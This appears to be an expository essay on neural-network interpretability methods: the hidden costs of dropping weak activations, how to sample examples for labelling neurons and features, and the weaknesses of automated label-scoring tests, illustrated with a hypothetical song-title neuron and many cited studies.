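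A small rise in average loss can hide serious damage to a rare ability. Suppose one token in every thousand depends on such an ability, and removing the weak activations doubles the loss on those tokens and changes nothing else. If the loss on those tokens was typical beforehand, the average loss would rise by only 0.1%. A permitted rise of 2.9% would allow the loss to double on almost 3% of all tokens.

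Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, raised a similar objection to how researchers evaluated sparse autoencoders. Replacing a model's activations with an autoencoder's reconstruction often raised the loss only slightly, but a model might lose half of its features, or even 90% of them, and still show only a modest rise. Bushnaq suggested translating the rise into training compute by asking how much less training would have produced an equally bad model. For example, if tenfold more compute lowers the loss by 10%, a 2.9% rise is equivalent to losing nearly half the compute. The true relation between loss and compute for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B could be quite different, and Neel Nanda warned in a reply to Bushnaq that it is hard to find the right curve for a given model. Even so, the translation is a reminder that a 2.9% rise in loss doesn't mean the model has lost 2.9% of its abilities.

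Tests on particular tasks give a more direct answer. In *Sirius*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2024) kept half of the MLP neurons in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, choosing them separately for each token by the size of the gate value. The table compares the reduced model with the intact one.

| Task | Intact model | Half the neurons kept |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about a passage (CoQA, F1 score) | 78.3 | 79.8 |
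| Summarising news (ROUGE score) | 12.4 | 11.7 |
| School mathematics problems (GSM8K) | 75.5% | 58.7% |
| Writing short programs (HumanEval) | 56.0% | 45.7% |

The model could still find and restate information in its prompt, but it became much worse at mathematics and programming. Choosing one set of neurons for the whole prompt, instead of a new set for each token, hurt performance far more and lowered the mathematics score to 38.6%.

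Zhou and colleagues then ran this coarser version alongside the intact model and corrected the tokens to which the intact model assigned the lowest probability. Correcting 6% of tokens recovered most of the lost mathematics score, and correcting 11% recovered all of it. The reasoning was usually sound apart from a few mistakes in the middle, which carried through to the answer. This explains how a small average effect can become a large one. If removing activations adds a 0.3% chance of a fatal mistake at each token, a 100-token solution has about a 26% chance of containing at least one.

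These results don't transfer directly to Goodfire's experiment. Zhou and colleagues ranked neurons by the gate value alone, so they could discard a neuron whose gate was small but whose full activation was large. They also used much older models. When Szatkowski and colleagues tested Qwen3-4B, the version trained to reason at length was slightly more robust than the ordinary one on GSM8K, but its score on a general knowledge test fell more sharply, partly because removing activations made its answers longer and they ran into a length limit. The share of activations that a model could tolerate losing also varied a lot between tasks. In LLaDA-8B, which generates a whole passage by gradual refinement, it ranged from 51% on a test of ambiguous pronouns to 83% on a test of physical common sense.

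Reasoning may have suffered in Goodfire's experiment as well. The part of the paper on sparsity has a section headed "Restoring reasoning with double-negative activations", which suggests that ranking activations by strength had removed something reasoning needed. Double-negative activations, in which both factors are below zero, are usually small, so keeping only the strongest activations discards most of them. Kong and colleagues found that grammar depended on negative gate values in about 1% of neurons, which supports the same explanation.

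Researchers who remove weights instead of activations have run into a similar problem. In *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026), pruning 70% of Qwen3-8B-Base's weights lowered its GSM8K score from 87.6% to 28.1%. Recall of facts declined more gradually. The pruned model still wrote well-formed arithmetic but left out a step of the problem. The paper warns that a model can keep its average prediction quality and multiple-choice scores but lose the ability to reason reliably in free text.

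These results show that average loss poorly predicts performance on multi-step work. They don't quite show that some rare behaviour depends on many weak activations, because mathematics and programming are common in training data and none of the experiments started with a rare behaviour. A direct test would choose the behaviour first, such as recalling an obscure fact or responding to one of the jailbreaks on testingthewaters's list. Researchers would then remove progressively stronger activations and score that behaviour separately from the average loss. They would also need to compare this with removing the same number of randomly chosen activations, since a fragile behaviour might fail after almost any damage.

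## How should examples be sampled and labels tested?

A labeller can read at most a few dozen examples of a neuron's firing, so the label depends heavily on how they choose those examples. Testing the label requires the same choice, and a label can pass one test and fail another only because the tests used examples from different parts of the activation range.

### One neuron sampled five ways

A hypothetical neuron in a language model fires on 1,000 tokens in a corpus of a million. Fifty firings are strong, with an activation of 10, and all of them fall on song titles. The other 950 are weak, with an activation of 1, and only 200 of those fall on song titles. The label "song titles" then fits 100% of the top ten examples, 25% of all firings (250 of 1,000) and 48% of the total activation (700 of 1,450). If the corpus has 300 song-title tokens, the neuron's recall is 83% (250 of 300).

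The table shows what five ways of sampling would turn up on average.

| Sample | Strong firings | Song titles |
|---|---|---|
| The ten strongest firings | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Twenty random firings | 1 of 20 | 5 of 20 |
| Two from each tenth of the ranked firings | 1 of 20 | 5 of 20 |
| Ten from each activation interval that contains any | 10 of 20 | 12 of 20 |
| Twenty drawn with probability proportional to activation | 7 of 20 | 10 of 20 |

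Someone who reads only the top ten examples will label the neuron "song titles" and miss that it usually fires on something else. Reading twenty random firings would correct this, but about 36% of such samples contain no strong firing, so the reader may not learn what makes the neuron fire strongly. Drawing two examples from each decile (tenth) of the ranking helps only a little, because half of the top decile consists of weak firings and both draws from it are weak about a quarter of the time.

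Equal-width intervals do better here. If the labeller divides the range from 0 to 10 into ten equal parts, only the lowest and highest contain any firings, and the sample includes ten examples from each. But the 12 song titles in 20 examples don't estimate the overall share, because the sample gives the 50 firings in the highest interval the same weight as the 950 in the lowest. The labeller has to report the intervals separately (100% song titles at the top, 21% at the bottom) or weight them by their number of firings, which brings the figure back to 25%. Ten examples are also too few to measure the share in the lower interval, since two song titles out of ten is compatible with a true share anywhere from about 3% to 56%.

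The last row uses the same weighting as the curve-detector study. When the chance of sampling a firing is proportional to its activation, the share of the sample that fits the label directly estimates the share of total activation that fits. Gorton chose training data for the InceptionV1 sparse autoencoders this way because most positions in an image produce only small activations. Gorton used equal-width intervals to choose examples for people to look at.

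None of the five samples can measure recall, because they contain only tokens on which the neuron fires. Adding random tokens on which it doesn't fire would hardly help, since only about one in 20,000 of them is a song title. Finding the 83% requires collecting song titles first.

A neuron's top examples can completely hide one of its responses. Bricken and colleagues searched the top 20 examples of all 512 neurons in a small language model for Arabic script. They found one neuron with a single Arabic example, and 18 of its other 19 examples were in English. The neuron whose activations best matched their Arabic feature responded to a mixture of non-English languages, and Arabic was only a small part of that mixture. The top examples would not have shown a reader that any of these neurons helped to represent Arabic.

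### Equal widths or equal counts?

*Neuron-based explanations of neural networks sacrifice completeness and interpretability* (2020) compares the two kinds of band directly, on the first layer of InceptionV1. It uses independent component analysis to look for statistically independent directions in the layer's activations, then visualizes 32 points along each direction. Points spaced evenly between the lowest and highest values gave the most informative pictures. Points spaced so that equal numbers of activations fell between them crowded around zero, where most activations lie. The researchers judged this by eye and had no measure of interpretability, but the result is what one would expect from the song-title neuron.

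Gorton divided the range from zero to a feature's highest observed activation into ten equal intervals and drew random ImageNet examples from each. The paper shows one feature from each of five early layers, and all five look consistent from weak activations to strong ones. The neurons that contribute most to these features are often harder to describe. For example, one feature in conv2d1 detects a brightness gradient, but the Circuits researchers had been unable to categorise the neuron most involved in it, unit 44. The autoencoder splits that neuron into features for brightness gradients at several orientations, colour contrast and more complex patterns.

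Five selected features can't show how common this consistency is, and Gorton didn't try to establish that. Gorton used intervals to avoid the interpretability illusion found in BERT, but intervals don't address differences between datasets, so a label that fits all ten on ImageNet could still fail on other images.

In 2026, researchers often combined top examples with samples from the full activation range. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives the labelling model up to ten top examples of a feature and five from each quartile of its non-zero activations. *DECODE* (2026), by contrast, uses five from each of four bands of activation strength and no separate top list. For the song-title neuron, the top quartile holds 250 firings, of which only 50 are strong. Five random draws from each quartile would therefore miss all the strong firings about a third of the time,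 whereas adding the top ten examples would always include ten of them. If a labeller can use 30 examples, the top ten plus five from each quartile is a sensible default, provided the labeller knows which examples came from which list.

### Do broader samples give better labels?

*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) compared ways of sampling examples for more than 500 sparse autoencoder features. The language model Llama 3.1 70B labelled each feature from 32-token passages that activated it. In different versions of the experiment, the passages came from the top of the activation range, from all activating passages at random, or from each decile.

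Another model then used the label in two tests. In the detection test, it read a passage and decided whether the feature fired anywhere in it. In the fuzzing test, it saw a passage with certain tokens marked and decided whether they were the ones the feature fired on. The researchers used 100 activating passages, ten from each decile, and 100 non-activating ones.

Labels written from top examples were better at ruling out passages that didn't activate the neuron, but missed more of those that did. All the labels did worse in the lower deciles, and those from top examples worsened fastest. On average, labels from top examples scored lower on both tests than labels from the two broader samples, which scored about the same as each other. The researchers point out that a test using only the most strongly activating passages would have hidden the difference.

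This is good evidence against labelling from top examples alone, at least when the label is meant to cover the whole range. But broad samples made some labels too general to be useful, as if someone had labelled the song-title neuron "nouns and names" after seeing its 20 random firings. Paulo and colleagues found labels from top examples more concise and specific. If a neuron responds to different things when it fires strongly and when it fires weakly, two short labels may be better than one that covers both.

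Automatic labellers can write labels of this kind. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) lists five example labels, one of which describes activation on the number "5" and low to moderate activation on personal names and some nouns. This label scored 0.57, the highest of the five, on a test of how well a label predicts activations.

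### Tests with people

A label or a set of examples should help people predict what a neuron will do. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2021) tested this on InceptionV1 in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*. Participants saw reference images for the two ends of a unit's range and then chose which of two new photographs would activate it strongly. They were right 92% of the time when the references were photographs and 82% of the time when they were optimised images. Guessing would have given 50%.

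These results support using dataset examples and suggest that an optimised image is a poor substitute for them. But they provide little evidence about the middle of the activation range, because the two new photographs also came from its extremes. The equivalent test for the song-title neuron would pair a song title that activates it strongly with a passage that doesn't activate it, and someone who knew only the top examples would get every pair right.

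*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) reports a similar test on nine image models. People scored lower when the images were less extreme, so a score from the extremes overstates how well people can predict a unit in general. The drop doesn't prove that units respond to different things at moderate activations. Some drop would be expected even for a unit whose activation perfectly tracks one feature, such as curves, because it is harder to choose between a good curve and a slightly flatter one than between a good curve and a blank wall.

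Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs trained to identify objects or scenes?*, tested how well single units worked as detectors, including some that other researchers had already described as object detectors. These units missed many images of their supposed object and also fired for many other objects. The song-title neuron shows the same gap, between its 100% and its 25%. Whether "object detector" is the wrong label depends on whether the label claims anything about weak firing.

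Bricken and colleagues tested examples from across the activation range because they thought their earlier work had relied too much on maximal examples. They divided each range into 11 equal intervals. One author then scored the intervals without knowing whether the examples came from a neuron or a sparse autoencoder feature. The score, out of 14, reflected how confident the annotator was in an explanation, how specific it was, and how well it agreed with the examples and the effect on the output. The annotator scored 412 intervals from 162 neurons and features. The median interval for a feature scored 12, and the higher intervals fitted the overall explanation better than the lower ones.

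One possible reason for the poorer fit at low activations is that the autoencoder learned a direction at a slight angle to the one the model uses. Suppose an "Arabic" feature points mostly along the right direction but also a little towards Hebrew. Arabic text will activate it strongly and Hebrew text weakly, so the mistake will show only in the lower intervals. Weak examples can therefore also reveal that the researcher has chosen a slightly wrong unit to label.

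### Predicting activations from the label

The best-known automated test comes from OpenAI's 2023 paper *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. GPT-4 read passages with a neuron's activation written beside each token, and proposed a label. Given only the label and some new text, GPT-4 then predicted the activation on each token, a step called simulation. The label's score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations. OpenAI did this for all 307,200 MLP neurons in GPT-2 XL. Most labels scored poorly, but more than 1,000 scored at least 0.8, which OpenAI took to mean that each accounted for most of its neuron's top-activating behaviour.

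The score depends on which text the simulator receives. Random text is more faithful, but Atkinson and Feucht (2024) explain in *Automated Interpretability* that neurons fire too rarely for a small random sample to represent them. OpenAI therefore also used "top-and-random" scoring, which combines top-activating passages with random ones and produced higher scores than random text alone.

The song-title neuron shows how much the two can differ. Suppose each passage has 64 tokens, the firings are scattered independently, and the simulator predicts 1 on every song title and 0 elsewhere.

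| Text used for scoring | Result for the label "song titles" |
|---|---|
| Five top passages and five random ones | Correlation of about 1.00 |
| Ten random passages | No firing at all in about 53% of samples, so no correlation exists |
| The whole corpus of a million tokens | Correlation of 0.52 |

In the first row, the five random passages contain a firing only about a quarter of the time. Even if one of them has a weak firing that the label doesn't predict, the correlation stays above 0.99, because five activations of 10 outweigh one activation of 1. A top-and-random score near 1 therefore shows that the label separates strong firing from silence, but gives almost no information about the 750 firings on other things.

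EleutherAI pointed out a related weakness. If a feature fires on the word "stop" only in certain contexts, a simulator given an overly broad label could mark "stop" everywhere and still get a high correlation, because the chosen passages contain many of the cases where the feature fires and few of those where it doesn't.

Bricken and colleagues changed the sample to deal with the first problem. For each feature, Claude predicted activations for 60 examples of nine tokens each. Half of the examples came from across the activation intervals, and the researchers corrected for having included so many firings. They scored the predictions with a rank correlation, which depends on the order of the activations rather than their size, so a few very strong firings couldn't dominate the result. They also tested the labels against the model's output by having Claude use a label to judge whether a feature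 or neuron would make a given token more likely. Claude was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing.

### Labels that fail on new sentences

In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested OpenAI's best labels on a random sample of 300 of the roughly 1,700 neurons whose labels scored at least 0.8. Starting from each label instead of from the neuron's firings, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fitted the label and put them into sentences. The researchers also searched a large corpus for sentences in which the neuron fired, and GPT-3.5 decided whether the text that made it fire matched the label.

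The neurons fired on 64% of the strings that matched their labels, and 50% of the strings they fired on matched their labels. Huang and colleagues treat the label as a prediction of firing, so they call the first figure precision and the second recall. The terms are swapped when the neuron is treated as a detector of the concept, as with the song titles. Under Huang and colleagues' definitions, the song-title neuron would have a precision of about 83% and a recall of about 25%.

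Some labels did not match the neuron's activations. The neuron labelled "days of the week" fired for "Wednesday" but not "Thursday", and also fired in a sentence about Philadelphia. One labelled "color-related words" responded to violet and pink, but not magenta.

Huang and colleagues explain how a label with a score above 0.8 can do this badly. Suppose a neuron fires only on "2000" but its label is "the years 2000 and 2001". OpenAI's test used five top passages and five random ones. If one passage in a thousand contains "2001", the five random passages have only about a 0.5% chance of revealing the mistake. Test sentences written from the label contain "2001" half the time, so they are much more likely to reveal it.

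The labels captured something, since they scored much better than random ones, which scored almost zero. The test was also strict because it counted any activation above zero as firing, while OpenAI's claim concerned the neurons' strongest activations. Some of the failures are probably weak firings that the labels weren't meant to cover. Weak firings can't explain the failure on "Thursday", though, because a neuron for days of the week should respond to it at least weakly.

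Huang and colleagues also found that higher OpenAI scores were not associated with better results on their test (the correlation was −0.1). But all 300 labels had scores between 0.8 and 1, and a correlation is hard to detect over such a narrow range, so this is weaker evidence against the scores than it may seem.

The wording of the labels was also ambiguous. More than 30% of OpenAI's labels contain the phrase "related to", and others have the form "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods", which leaves it unclear whether the neuron should fire on a question mark. A labeller can avoid some of this ambiguity by writing down a few borderline cases in advance, with a prediction for each.

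### Does changing the neuron change the answer?

A label may correctly predict when a neuron fires and still be wrong about what the neuron does in the model. Huang and colleagues tested for this by swapping activations between prompts. A model given "The year after 2023 is" should answer 2024. If certain neurons encode the year, then replacing their activations with those from "The year after 2000 is" should change the answer to 2001.

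They ran such tests for numbers, verbs, time expressions and locations, which together covered 27% of OpenAI's labels. For each concept, they selected a percentage of the neurons in one or more layers, starting with those whose labels for the concept scored highest. Except with the number labels, swapping these neurons changed the answer no more often than swapping equally many random ones. Swapping neurons chosen because their activations tracked the concept on the test inputs changed the answer far more often than either. In the first layer, the best 20% of neurons by this measure accounted for 80% of the effect.

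So the neurons contained the relevant information, but the labels were a poor guide to which neurons held it. The researchers also found no task in which changing a single neuron changed the answer as predicted. This is weaker evidence against an individual label, because a neuron can contribute to an answer without being able to change it alone. Arora and colleagues later needed about 200 neurons to account for subject–verb agreement, even though they had chosen those neurons by their effect.

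Some units are easier to describe by their effect than by their inputs. Paulo and colleagues found a feature that made the model produce words related to reputation, but they had no simple description of the text that activated it. To score a description of a feature's effect, they changed the feature while the model was writing and measured whether the resulting text made the description more plausible. Features with low fuzzing scores tended to do slightly better on this test, so a poor input label doesn't prove that a unit is uninterpretable.

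More recent results for neurons are more encouraging. Shone and Dunlap selected neurons using top-activating passages, automated descriptions and a reading of each neuron's output vector. Adding the selected neurons' output vectors to a model's activations steered its behaviour about as well as trained methods did. The selection used information about outputs as well as inputs, so the result doesn't support labels made from top passages alone. It suggests that the labels in Huang's study failed partly because they described only what makes a neuron fire.

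### Good scores without a good label

A test can also give a high score for reasons unrelated to the label. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) examined the stored fuzzing tests for 500 random GPT-2 small features on Neuronpedia, a website that publishes feature labels. In 91.3% of the activating examples, the token with the highest activation was exactly in the centre of the passage. A rule that answered "yes" whenever the centre token was marked reached a balanced accuracy of 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language models that read the labels.

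OpenAI's simulation data had a similar flaw, because each neuron's top-activating passages came first in the list. Pooled across neurons, a rule that predicted activity on only the first five passages had a correlation of 0.227 with the real activations, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's simulator. GPT-4 may not have used the order, but knowing which passages were the top ones still predicted the activations better than reading the labels did.

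Chen removed the positional clue by cutting passages out of natural text at random positions. The best rule based on position alone then scored 0.015. A scoring model reached 0.331 with the real labels, but only 0.013 with labels shuffled between features. Any labelling project could easily add this shuffling control. If swapping the labels hardly changes the score, the test isn't measuring the labels.

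*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) uses a test with no written label. A judge model reads ten passages for one unit and ten for another, then picks which unit a new passage belongs to. All the passages are cut around the strongest activation in the same way, so the judge can't use its position as a clue. The researchers run the test once with each unit's ten strongest passages and once with one passage from each of ten equal-count activation bands. Comparing the results shows how much of a unit's apparent clarity depends on the top of its range.

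Even a fair test can be unstable. van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, scored sparse autoencoder features repeatedly while changing one part of the procedure at a time, such as the corpus, the random draw of activating examples or the wording of the label. They measured reliability as the share of the variation in scores that came from stable differences between features:

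reliability = (variation between features) / (variation between features + variation within each feature).

A value near 1 means the same features score well each time. Values below 0.5 count as poor. The estimate can fall slightly below zero by chance.

| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draw of examples, Pythia-160M | −0.02 | 0.18 | 0.35 |
| Draw of examples, Apertus-8B | −0.05 | 0.07 | 0.16 |
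| Wording of the label, Pythia-160M | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.24 |
| Wording of the label, Apertus-8B | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.27 |

When different examples were drawn from the same corpus, the simulation scores of individual features were almost unrelated to their earlier scores. The ten features that seemed easiest to interpret in one draw overlapped with the top ten in another about as much as chance would predict. The average scores across all features changed much less, so averages alone would not have revealed this instability.

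These results and those of Paulo and colleagues can both hold, although they seem to conflict. Paulo and colleagues compared automated scores with human ratings of 81 labels and found that fuzzing agreed with people best (a rank correlation of 0.69), followed by simulation (0.60) and detection (0.59). A score can match people's judgement on one set of examples and still change when someone draws another set. For a single neuron, it would be safer to repeat the test on several draws and report the spread. Paulo and colleagues estimated that detection and fuzzing each cost at most a fifth as much as simulation, which makes repeating them affordable.

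### What Goodfire's three scores cover

Goodfire's descriptions of neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, written by AI agents that could run experiments, have the best results so far. Tigges and colleagues tested them in three ways, each covering a different part of the activation range.

The 95% accuracy at telling activating passages from random text applies only to the part of the activation range that the activating passages were drawn from. For the song-title neuron, a judge using the label "song titles" would score 100% if the activating passages all came from strong firings. If they were a random sample of all firings, the judge would recognise only a quarter of them and score about 63% on an even mix of activating and silent passages. A description has to fit at least 90% of the activating passages to reach 95% on an even mix, which is far better than OpenAI's typical label, whichever part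 of the range was sampled.

However, random text makes for an easy test. If a neuron fires on song titles and one random passage in a hundred is about music, the label "anything about music" would score almost as well as "song titles", because the test would rarely include a music passage on which the neuron is silent. For this reason, *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* tests labels on up to 50 passages in which the feature is silent but a similar feature fires, as well as 50 random silent passages. It also uses separate articles for writing and testing labels, and has two language models test each other's labels. For the song-title neuron, similar hard cases might be lyrics, album names and film titles.

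The 73% comes from a test of the neuron's effect. The researchers removed the neuron and used the description to simulate its activation on each token in its high-activation regimes, the two tails that hold about 6% of its activations. The simulated values reversed 73% of the reversible damage. If removing a neuron raised the loss by 100 units and 80 of those were reversible, the simulation would reverse about 58.

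OpenAI had proposed a similar test in 2023, though it mostly relied on correlation because the test was expensive. Atkinson and Feucht give its formula as

ablation score = 1 − (change in output with simulated activations) / (change in output with the mean activation),

where both changes are relative to the intact model. A perfect simulation scores 1, and one no better than the neuron's average scores 0. This kind of test is more informative than a correlation because it gives most weight to the activations that affect the model's predictions. Goodfire's 73% applies to the two tails, where most of the influence lies, but it doesn't show that the description predicts anything in the other 94% of activations.

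The written inputs that activate the neuron more strongly than anything in the 10-billion-token corpus cover the smallest part of the activation range. Like optimised images, they show that a pattern is enough to make the neuron fire very strongly, but they don't rule out other causes of firing. An agent told that the invented neuron responds to song titles could write a page of them that activates it more strongly than any passage in the corpus, yet the label would still leave three quarters of the neuron's firings unexplained.
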